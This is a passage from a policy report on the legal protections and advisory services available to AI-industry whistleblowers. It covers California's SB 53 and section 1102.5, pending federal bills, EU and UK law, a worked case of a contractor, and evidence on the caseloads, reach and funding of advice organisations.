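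Anonymous conversations also take longer. If an adviser replies within a day and the insider logs in every two days, each exchange could take three days, and five clarifying questions could take fifteen. They could settle those questions by phone in ten minutes. For an engineer worried about next week's release, giving a lawyer her name and number may be worth the risk.

Anonymity also makes a lawyer's work harder. Without names, the lawyer can't properly check for conflicts of interest, and the caller might be a manager whom another client has accused. The lawyer also can't tell a frightened engineer from a company investigator trying to find out what the organisation knows. The caller may therefore get only general advice until she says who she is.

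Anonymity may do an employee the most harm if she is dismissed. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at companies listed in the US, she has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had made the report. If she hid her identity well, the company can say that it neither knew nor suspected. California law also protects employees whose employer only believes that they have reported something or are about to, but they still need evidence of that belief. A dismissal soon after an anonymous report might look like a coincidence, though a manager's remark about "whoever has been talking to lawyers" might help.

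An insider can reduce these drawbacks by staying anonymous to everyone except one lawyer. The lawyer can check for conflicts, call her the same day and keep a dated record of what she said. In the United States, the lawyer can submit a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission without naming her, and she can remain eligible for a reward. None of this proves that her employer knew about the report. If she wants protection that depends on such proof, she may eventually have to tell the company herself, and her lawyer can help her decide when.

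## What advice is worth where the law protects little

An insider who gives up her anonymity needs to know what she could do if the company fired her. American law offers little protection for many warnings about AI, and people who study the subject disagree about how much a lawyer can do with the protection there is.

Some think the law has to change first. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a campaign page by a US non-profit, warns that the misconduct AI insiders want to report may not be illegal. Most American retaliation laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, so a lawyer may only be able to tell such an insider that she has no protection.

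Others think existing law covers more than insiders realise. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, harshly criticises the state's AI statute but adds that California's courts already let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. In Luskin's view, this gives AI employees significant rights without the statute's "near impossible burdens". An employment lawyer will know about these rights, which an engineer won't find by reading the statute.

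Part of the value of legal advice is that a lawyer can direct a whistleblower to a reporting route the law protects. This help is worth most when the law protects some reports and not others, as it does in the United States. As an invented example, suppose that one report in five leads to dismissal, that dismissal costs an engineer $500,000, and that with legal protection she recovers $300,000 of the loss on average. Reporting without protection has an expected cost of 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000, and reporting with it has an expected cost of 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000. A lawyer who directs her to a protected route therefore saves her $60,000 on average. If the law protected every route, or none, the lawyer couldn't save her anything this way.

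### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code is the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published by the think tank LawAI. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

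The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke the law, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and sensible mistake. The section also applies when reporting is part of her job. This helps red-teamers and safety researchers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that employers elsewhere can argue that such people were merely doing their work.

If a California employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation until the employer offers another reason. An engineer who reports on 1 March and loses her job on 20 May, 80 days later, is covered by this presumption. If she loses her job on 10 June instead, she isn't covered, though she can still try to prove retaliation. A lawyer who knows this will tell her to put the report in writing and date it.

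The section has two large gaps for AI insiders. It doesn't cover independent contractors, and it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

The public-policy claim that Luskin mentions can fill part of the second gap. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a quality inspector sue over losing his job after he complained internally about defective aircraft parts. The court based the public policy on federal aviation safety rules. Far fewer rules cover AI, and LawAI notes that even with a lawyer's help, a whistleblower often can't predict how a court will apply this kind of law. Luskin's point is therefore strongest where a statute or regulation already addresses something close to the danger.

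### What SB 53 added

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer that month. Companies have trained many models since, so an adviser has to check whether the insider's employer now meets these thresholds.

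The act lets some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and killing someone. LawAI thinks the phrase probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety. Depending on how broadly it is read, it could also include information-security staff, or it could include only part of the safety team.

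A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

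- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list doesn't include a cyberattack that a person directs, or a model that helps someone plan a bombing with conventional explosives, however many people might die.

SB 53's requirement that large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework, is less conspicuous but probably more useful to most insiders. A company that breaks a safety promise in its framework now breaks the law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, whatever her role and however small the danger. Large developers must also publish a report before they release a new model, and may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage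 catastrophic risk.

Bullock and Arnold wrote before SB 53 passed, so this changes the answer for their hypothetical company, which misstated its cyberattack tests and had weak safeguards. The attacks they imagine would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the $1 billion threshold, and a person would direct them. But if a large developer's framework promised strong safeguards against cyberattacks, an employee could now report the broken promise. The company might still have a defence, because a late amendment exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

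Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update, and tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause, which is harder to show, to be protected against retaliation. Nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to work out who wrote the report.

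### What a dismissed employee could recover

Only a lawsuit could seriously deter a company from retaliating, because California can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. It is also less than 2% of the median pay for Anthropic engineers, which is about $557,000 a year according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch.

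Equity makes up between 44% and 57% of that pay, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. The statutes don't mention equity, which supports the view that insiders need better laws. But Ganz and Koch say earlier court decisions make it likely that a whistleblower could recover lost equity, and they call a specialist lawyer critical for anyone affected. An engineer who read only the statute might wrongly assume that she couldn't recover her shares.

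An engineer on a work visa usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job, so a court order to stop retaliation may matter more to her than money. SB 53 lets courts grant such orders quickly. She should also see an immigration lawyer before she reports.

### The late amendments to SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, advisers and board members, but amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed them, the San Francisco Public Press reported. A California State Assembly analysis confirms that contractors lost their protection and that the maximum penalty for breaking the act fell from $10 million to $1 million. The newspaper found that the act gives a misleading impression of broad protection, and critics it quoted see that protection as little more than an illusion. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower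 would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough.

The criticism is right about contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press. The Signals Network also objected to the narrower scope.

But the act's clause on reports, which FindLaw reproduces, protects warnings of a danger that hasn't yet materialised, and reports that the developer has violated the act. The newspaper is therefore wrong to say that the act mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. It mistakes the list of critical safety incidents, three of which require actual harm, for a list of what employees may report, when the act uses that list to define who is covered. Rosenberg's objection also goes too far, because reasonable cause to believe requires much less than proof. The threshold for deaths or serious injuries was also lowered in insiders' favour,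 from 100 in the draft that LawAI analysed in 2025.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it protects reports about practices that may not violate any law, and that it was the first he knew of to do so. The bill does protect such reports, but laws for aviation, cars and railways had done so for years. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said the aim was to balance public safety against the companies' fear of losing trade secrets. That fear is a poor explanation for excluding contractors. The act protects nobody who goes to the press, and a contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who does.

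According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Wiener's office attributed the changes to [discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics] but wouldn't say who asked for which edit. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the protections look inadequate on their face but could still become much better if the state interprets them generously. A lawyer can argue for that interpretation but can't promise that a court will agree.

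### Laws that insiders may overlook

Many AI companies sell to the US government, so general whistleblower laws for contractors may protect their staff. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code forbids defence contractors to retaliate against employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can report to the company's own investigators, an inspector general or a member of Congress, among others. A similar law covers other federal contractors. The Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so these protections could matter to thousands of people.

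A company might argue that the danger must relate to its government contract, and the law is untested for AI models. Still, the law is the best evidence that a lawyer can find protection an insider wouldn't know to look for. According to the Congressional Record, the House has also considered the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would extend the law to cover reprisals that a federal employee orders.

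State law can also help. New York protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths, and it covers independent contractors. Illinois uses a similar danger standard. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Because protections vary by state, a remote worker's lawyer needs to know where the worker lives and which state's law governs the contract.

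### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give the whole country one standard. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who report one of the following:

- a violation of federal law related to AI;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology;
- a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security.

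Federal employees have worked under a similar danger standard for decades, and courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A danger to a dozen people could qualify if the insider could describe how it would happen. Bullock and Arnold note that a general fear that AI will someday escape control probably wouldn't qualify. They add that the bill protects reports to the government or inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups, and that no contract could waive its protections.

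Individual contractors would gain the most from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The House version names independent contractors. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's research centre CITP, interprets the bill as covering former employees too. But in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AIWI's analysis of the bill, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn of gaps for evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, and for employees who report violations of state AI law. In California, section 1102.5 would still protect an employee who reported a breach of SB 53.

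In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers agreed on. The committee says this text came from its own June bill and the bill the House passed in July, and mentions no version passed by the full Senate. The amendment therefore probably never won a Senate vote, and would be in the final bill only if the negotiators added it. Before telling any client that she has new rights, a lawyer should check for the amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), most likely in the division called "Other Matters". Even if the amendment is there, it protects nobody until the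 bill becomes law.

The Great American AI Act is further from passing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It includes whistleblower protections, according to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. In July, Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That bill defines catastrophic risk using SB 53's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

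The draft could also weaken protection for insiders. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override covered SB 53, breaking a promise in a safety framework might no longer violate state law, and employees would then lose the easiest way to bring a safety concern under section 1102.5. New federal duties could give them another way, because the section also covers violations of federal law.

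All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. An insider deciding what to do in December 2026 can't rely on them.

### Europe and Britain

Article 20 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to give potential whistleblowers access to free, "comprehensive and independent information and advice" on procedures, remedies and protection against retaliation. Germany assigns this task to the official offices that receive reports, while the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority has a separate advice department. Neither country requires these advisers to tell an engineer whether a model is dangerous, so their advice replaces some of what a free lawyer does but not what Third Opinion's experts do.

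Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The whistleblower doesn't have to show that a minimum number of people might die. The directive also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. She can report directly to an authority, which must normally acknowledge her report within 7 days and give feedback within 3 months. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

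The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and receive replies through a secure inbox. The tool takes reports but doesn't give advice. Describing a concern there is already a disclosure, so an insider who is still unsure should get advice first.

American insiders need particular care with it. The American trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to a "Federal, State, or local government official", and a European official probably isn't one. The directive is also unlikely to protect an engineer in San Francisco from an American employer.

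Britain protects "workers", which includes many agency staff and contractors but not people who are genuinely in business for themselves. A danger to health or safety is enough to bring a report, or a conversation with a lawyer, under the law's protection. Workers can report to their employer or to an official regulator for the subject, and to the press only under strict conditions. Britain has no general AI regulator, so an adviser may have to work out which existing regulator covers the problem. A dismissed worker has only seven days to ask a tribunal for an order that keeps her pay coming until the case is decided.

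### A contractor and the skipped tests

Maya, a hypothetical contractor, tests models for a large AI developer in San Francisco and invoices it monthly. Two days after a new model's release, she finds that the company skipped testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Maya's lawyer would first ask whether she is really a contractor. Under California law, a company that calls someone a contractor generally has to prove that it doesn't control her work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business doing that kind of work. An AI developer would struggle to show that testing models is outside its usual business. Maya may therefore legally be an employee without knowing it, though this isn't certain because some professional services fall under a looser test. If an outside evaluation firm employs her, section 1102.5 protects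 her against retaliation by that firm but does little to stop the AI company from ending the firm's contract.

If a court would treat Maya as an employee, the lawyer would then read the company's framework. If it promises biological-weapons tests before every major release, skipping them probably broke the law, and Maya doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. The framework is public, so the lawyer can check what it promises before Maya reveals any confidential documents.

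If the framework makes no such promise, she has to rely on the danger itself. Her job probably makes her a covered employee, but a skipped test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. She would have a much better case if the previous model had nearly given expert-level help and the new one is more capable. An expert working for her lawyer could help her judge this. If the likely harm is 20 injuries, SB 53 doesn't protect her warning, although the public-policy claim might.

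The table shows her likely protection under the two California statutes.

| Maya's situation | She tells a manager | She tells the state attorney general | She tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee; the company broke its framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee in a safety role; no violation, but a danger above SB 53's threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee; no violation and a smaller danger | No | No | No |
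| Genuine contractor | No | No | No |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably change the first two columns to "yes" in every row if the danger was substantial and specific, but it would not change the last column. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that the law should protect a warning whoever hears it, but Ganz and Koch don't recommend this for the United States because it would be unprecedented there.

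If Maya is a genuine contractor, her lawyer can't give her the protection the legislature removed. The lawyer can still check whether the federal contractor laws apply, negotiate with the company without naming her, or report to the attorney general on her behalf. If the company promised the tests, an employee on the same team could report the same facts with far more protection than Maya has.

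## Whether the services reach people and change what they do

A lawyer can help a contractor like Maya only if she knows that free lawyers exist and one of them has time for her. The best evidence comes from organisations that count the people who contact them. There is much less evidence about AI insiders, and almost nobody has measured what people would have done without advice.

### How many people ask for help

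The British charity Protect has the largest caseload of the organisations that publish yearly figures. It took on 3,589 new cases in 2025, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). It had counted 3,336 in 2024, and Law Gazette (2024) reported 3,047 for 2023. Few of these callers are likely to work on advanced AI. Health and social care accounted for 27% of the 2025 cases and education for 13%, and 44% of the callers who gave their income earned less than £30,000 a year.

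The Signals Network is smaller but takes more technology cases. It received 556 requests for help in 2025 and directly supported 79 people, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). Its director, Halgand-Mishra (2025), told journalists in *GIJN 2025* that it had received 151 requests in 2024 and supported 40 people. The number of people supported nearly doubled, but the share of requests that led to support fell from 26% to 14%. The organisation doesn't explain what happened to the other 477 requests in 2025. Some may have been outside its remit, and it may have referred others elsewhere.

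AIWI says in its directory that a third of The Signals Network's roughly 40 cases in one year were in technology, or about 13 people. The Signals Network's *2025 in focus* puts technology and AI together at 11% of its 2025 cases, or about nine people, some of whom may not have worked in AI. The Signals Network may therefore have helped fewer technology workers even as its caseload doubled, unless the two figures define technology differently.

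The organisations also count different things, so their totals don't show which of them does the most.

| Organisation | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 3,589 in 2025 | New cases, which can involve anything from a phone call to years of support |
| The Signals Network | 556 in 2025 | Requests for help from any sector |
| The Signals Network | 79 in 2025 | People who received direct support, such as a referral to a lawyer or therapist, or a safe house |
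| Psst | About 100 in its first year | Requests for support |

Third Opinion has not published its total, which could be small even if the service works. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that perhaps only dozens of people face the most critical decisions. If he is right, a service that helped ten of them well would have reached a large share of its intended users.

### Who calls an advice line, and when

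Most people who call Protect seem to have spoken up already. In 2025, 71% of its callers said their employer had victimised them, dismissed them or pushed them towards resignation after they raised a concern. If the 71% is a share of all callers, at most 29% called before reporting anything. This fits AIWI's belief that people look for help too late, though people who have just lost a job also have the most reason to call.

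One caller, whom Protect calls Georgia, worked in luxury retail and noticed that her manager was overcharging a customer and keeping the difference. She reported this through the company's whistleblowing channel and asked for her name to be kept secret. The company called her to a meeting with the manager she had accused, and dismissed her the next day. She contacted Protect only when the deadline for a tribunal claim was close. The charity told her she could also bring claims against the individuals responsible, and she won a five-figure settlement. An adviser could have suggested ways to protect her identity if she had called before reporting, but by the time she did call, the advice could only help her get compensation.

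In 2013, the charity, then called Public Concern at Work, and the University of Greenwich published an analysis of 1,000 of the charity's cases. About three-quarters of the callers said nobody had done anything about the wrongdoing, and 15% said they had lost their jobs. Wim Vandekerckhove and Arron Phillips later examined 868 cases from the advice line to see whom people told, and in what order. Callers generally raised their concern at least twice inside the organisation before they went outside, if they ever did, and tended to look for a more independent listener each time.

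An AI insider's first report may therefore be the start of a long process, and an adviser can help her plan for it. For example, if she expects her manager to ignore her, she can write the first email so that a board member or regulator could also understand it.

These records can't show how risky it is to speak up, because people whose employers fix the problem have little reason to call. Suppose 1,000 workers raise a concern and 100 of them suffer retaliation. If half of those 100 call an advice line but only 2% of the other 900 do, 50 of the 68 callers will have suffered retaliation. That is 74% of callers, although the true rate among all the workers is 10%. AI engineers may also differ from typical callers, since many of them can afford a private lawyer.

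Protect reports that 89% of callers who gave feedback understood their rights and options better after talking to an adviser, and 84% found the advice helpful or very helpful. It acknowledges that few callers respond and plans to collect more answers in 2026. Callers who understand their options better may still act no differently. The most direct evidence of changed behaviour is a single comment that Protect chose to print, from a caller who had taken a concern to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care in England. The caller had not thought this was possible before talking to the charity.

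### What AI insiders say in surveys

AIWI's first survey suggests that the services are almost unknown among the people they are for. In interim results that Koch gave to The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, over 90% of respondents could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their own company claims to have. No respondent was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

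Koch gave no sample size, and as few as 11 people could have produced these percentages, since ten out of 11 is 91% and six out of 11 is 55%. Even if AIWI had chosen 11 people at random, the true share who couldn't name a support organisation might be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. But AIWI recruited through a public call and its own network, and people in that network probably know more about whistleblower support than their colleagues, so the true share could be higher than 90%.

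AIWI has since developed a second survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. They can answer a five-minute core survey and then a ten-minute extension. The questions cover awareness of possible concerns, how people evaluate them, which channels they know and what stops them from speaking up. Respondents can also book an encrypted video interview. The invitation doesn't mention contractors, so we may learn little from the results about people in Maya's position.

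AIWI has to check that respondents work for these companies without learning who they are. It does this in four ways:

- It recruits through routes that give it some idea of who is answering.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer.
- It removes answers that contradict each other in ways that suggest bad faith.

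These checks should keep out most pranksters, but not a manager who wants to make the company look good, because the manager would know the trivia too. They could also exclude real insiders, since a cautious engineer who skips the trivia, as the survey allows, might look like an outsider.

AIWI's privacy promises also need clarification. It advertises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". It may mean it records how long people take to complete the survey but not their network addresses. Respondents should be able to find out exactly what it records before they start the survey.

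AIWI plans to publish a report on the survey but doesn't appear to have released any results yet. The results could show how many insiders know about the services, if AIWI also publishes how many people responded and how it found them. They are less likely to show whether advice changes anyone's decision, because that would require answers from people who had used it.

### What professional help did in known cases

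Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, reached Whistleblower Aid through a mutual acquaintance in spring 2021. She had access to tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and was already in touch with a Wall Street Journal reporter. The lawyers gave her an alias, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, and provided documents to Congress. She revealed her name in October, after the first articles had appeared and two days before she testified to the Senate. The law could protect the reports she had made to the government by then, but it might not protect her disclosures to the press.

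Whistleblower Aid also represented Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, whom the company dismissed in January 2022. That June, Zatko signed a settlement with Twitter, reportedly worth about $7 million. It barred him from criticising the company in public but allowed him to speak to Congress and file whistleblower complaints with the government. Someone who read only the ban on criticism might have thought he had to stay silent. In July, Whistleblower Aid sent his allegations about Twitter's security to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and in September he testified to the Senate.

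The Signals Network can describe only one of the 79 people it supported in 2025, and she didn't work in technology. Victoria Flores, a former commander in a California sheriff's office, sued over alleged retaliation for raising concerns about inmate deaths. The Signals Network says it helped her set up secure communications, understand how to disclose information safely and prepare for publicity. It says she spoke publicly when "protections were fully in place". But according to her lawsuit, she had already suffered the retaliation by then.

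These cases show that lawyers can organise a disclosure well, but they don't test pre-disclosure advice, because none of the three whistleblowers was still asking whether there was anything to worry about. Haugen was already convinced that Facebook was doing harm, Zatko had lost his job, and Flores had complained internally many times.

Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that Google dismissed a researcher who had reported research misconduct internally, and eventually settled the case. Through a friend, the researcher had found a lawyer with some background in whistleblowing law. The researcher's emails happened to contain a word, probably "fraud", that helped establish legal protection. An adviser could have suggested that word before the first email. This is a second-hand account of one case, but it shows how a few minutes of early advice could matter years later.

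AIWI's *Case Studies* can't show whether whistleblowers who had legal support fared better than those who didn't. AIWI identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and technology and has published 22 of them, six with names and 16 without. It reports that all six named cases affected the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and cases that nobody noticed couldn't have entered the collection. It is also unknown whether three of the six named people had formal legal support.

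The 16 anonymous cases all date from March 2025 to February 2026, and six concern OpenAI. AIWI took them from public reports, which may not mention any help the sources received. Some insiders have told AIWI that they think a journalist is their only option. If many others think the same, the advice services are failing to reach people who might have chosen a safer route.

### Why good advice can leave no trace

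Suppose 100 insiders ask for advice. Experts reassure 60 of them, 25 persuade their companies to fix the problem, 10 report confidentially to a regulator, and 5 go to the press. The public learns only about the last 5, and would learn about the same 5 if the experts had wrongly reassured all 60, at least until something went wrong.

The Signals Network says it helps people decide whether to "act, wait or not proceed at all", but it doesn't say how many chose each option. The 78 of its 79 clients who stayed anonymous didn't necessarily decide against acting. The organisation works with journalists to support their sources, so some of the 78 may have appeared in news stories without their names.

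A service could learn more by asking each person, before and after the advice, what they plan to do. Suppose 20 of 50 people planned to contact a journalist before talking to a lawyer, and only six still did afterwards. That would be fair evidence that the advice had changed their plans, though not that the new plans were better. To judge that, the service would have to follow up months later, which is hard when it has no way to contact people. But Third Opinion could still ask users about their plans both before and after the advice, before it deletes their conversations.

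### Small staffs and uncertain money

Psst had five employees in August 2025, according to Jones, plus a network of outside lawyers who work for free or for a share of any money they win. AIWI lists ten team members, including three volunteers and the head of Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which hosts AIWI. Teams of this size can handle a few questions at a time, but a scandal could overwhelm them. OpenAI's exit agreements may have bound more than 500 people. If one in ten of them had contacted Psst in the same week, it would have received half as many requests that week as in its whole first year.

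The Signals Network was already under this kind of strain in mid-2025, when it considered cutting its protection programme, team and fund, according to its *289% increase in 2025!* (2025). Requests were rising sharply, and it wrote that "fundraising has never been so hard". After it appealed for help, donors gave enough to stabilise the fund, but it says it still needs more.

Its budget for the year to June 2026 includes $738,000 in spending, of which $580,000 is for staff and consultants and $105,000 is for the Whistleblower Protection Program. At the rates AIWI gives for lawyers in retaliation cases, $105,000 would cover about five cases at $20,000 each, or roughly half of one at $200,000. It could support many more cases if lawyers worked for free. An insider who expects a long legal fight should ask what an organisation can commit to in writing, because its grants are discretionary and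 its finances could change before the case ends.

Early advice is less vulnerable to these limits. A two-hour conversation costs little, even with a paid lawyer, and may prevent a mistake that would cost far more to repair. A shortage of money will probably first cause slower replies and more refusals.

### Donors and campaigns

Several organisations that advise insiders also want to change how companies or governments treat AI. At least six of the eight providers compared above have signed AIWI's call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies: LASST, Psst, The Signals Network, Government Accountability Project, WHISPeR and Whistleblower-Netzwerk. In the article with Sayidali and colleagues, Koch also urged Congress to pass stronger protections.

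The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, signed AIWI's call, and in 2025 gave money to The Signals Network. AIWI contributed to the research behind the Institute's grades for whistleblowing systems, according to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). The Institute then used the findings to call for published policies, shortly before AIWI launched its own campaign for them. The agreement between the Institute and AIWI is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

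LASST's funding has a similar background. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, gave LASST a grant of $278,000. Tallinn makes such grants with advice from outside recommenders, and Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Nathan Labenz, the AIWI donor, among the recommenders for the 2025 round. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which might worry an employee of the company. Sceptics of extinction risk might instead be concerned that Tallinn has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction.

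These connections could affect advice. An organisation that wants a new law benefits from a dramatic public case, as the bills that followed Kokotajlo's case showed, so it might be tempted to encourage an insider to speak publicly when a quiet report would serve her better. Donors who care most about catastrophe might also prefer to fund help for someone worried about biological weapons rather than someone worried about working conditions.

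The Signals Network says in *Impact* that it advocates only for better protection for whistleblowers. Its annual report adds that whistleblowers don't need "pressure, urgency or attention". AIWI promises to take no action without the consent of the person it is helping. Better legal protection is also plainly in their clients' interests. The AI companies have interests of their own. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

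The Signals Network's answer is stronger than any LASST could give, because LASST describes public advocacy on emerging technology as part of its core work. But US ethics rules forbid LASST's lawyers to let a donor or anyone else who pays for a case interfere with their judgment on behalf of the client. AIWI's staff have no such professional safeguard behind their promise about consent.

Protect earns most of its income by training and advising employers, so a worker might fear that it would favour an employer that is a customer. Protect says this work is crucial because employers need good systems to act on their staff's warnings. Its help for Georgia shows that it will advise a worker on suing an employer, though Protect doesn't say whether her employer was a customer. Before describing her concern, a Google DeepMind engineer in London could ask Protect whether Google pays it for anything.
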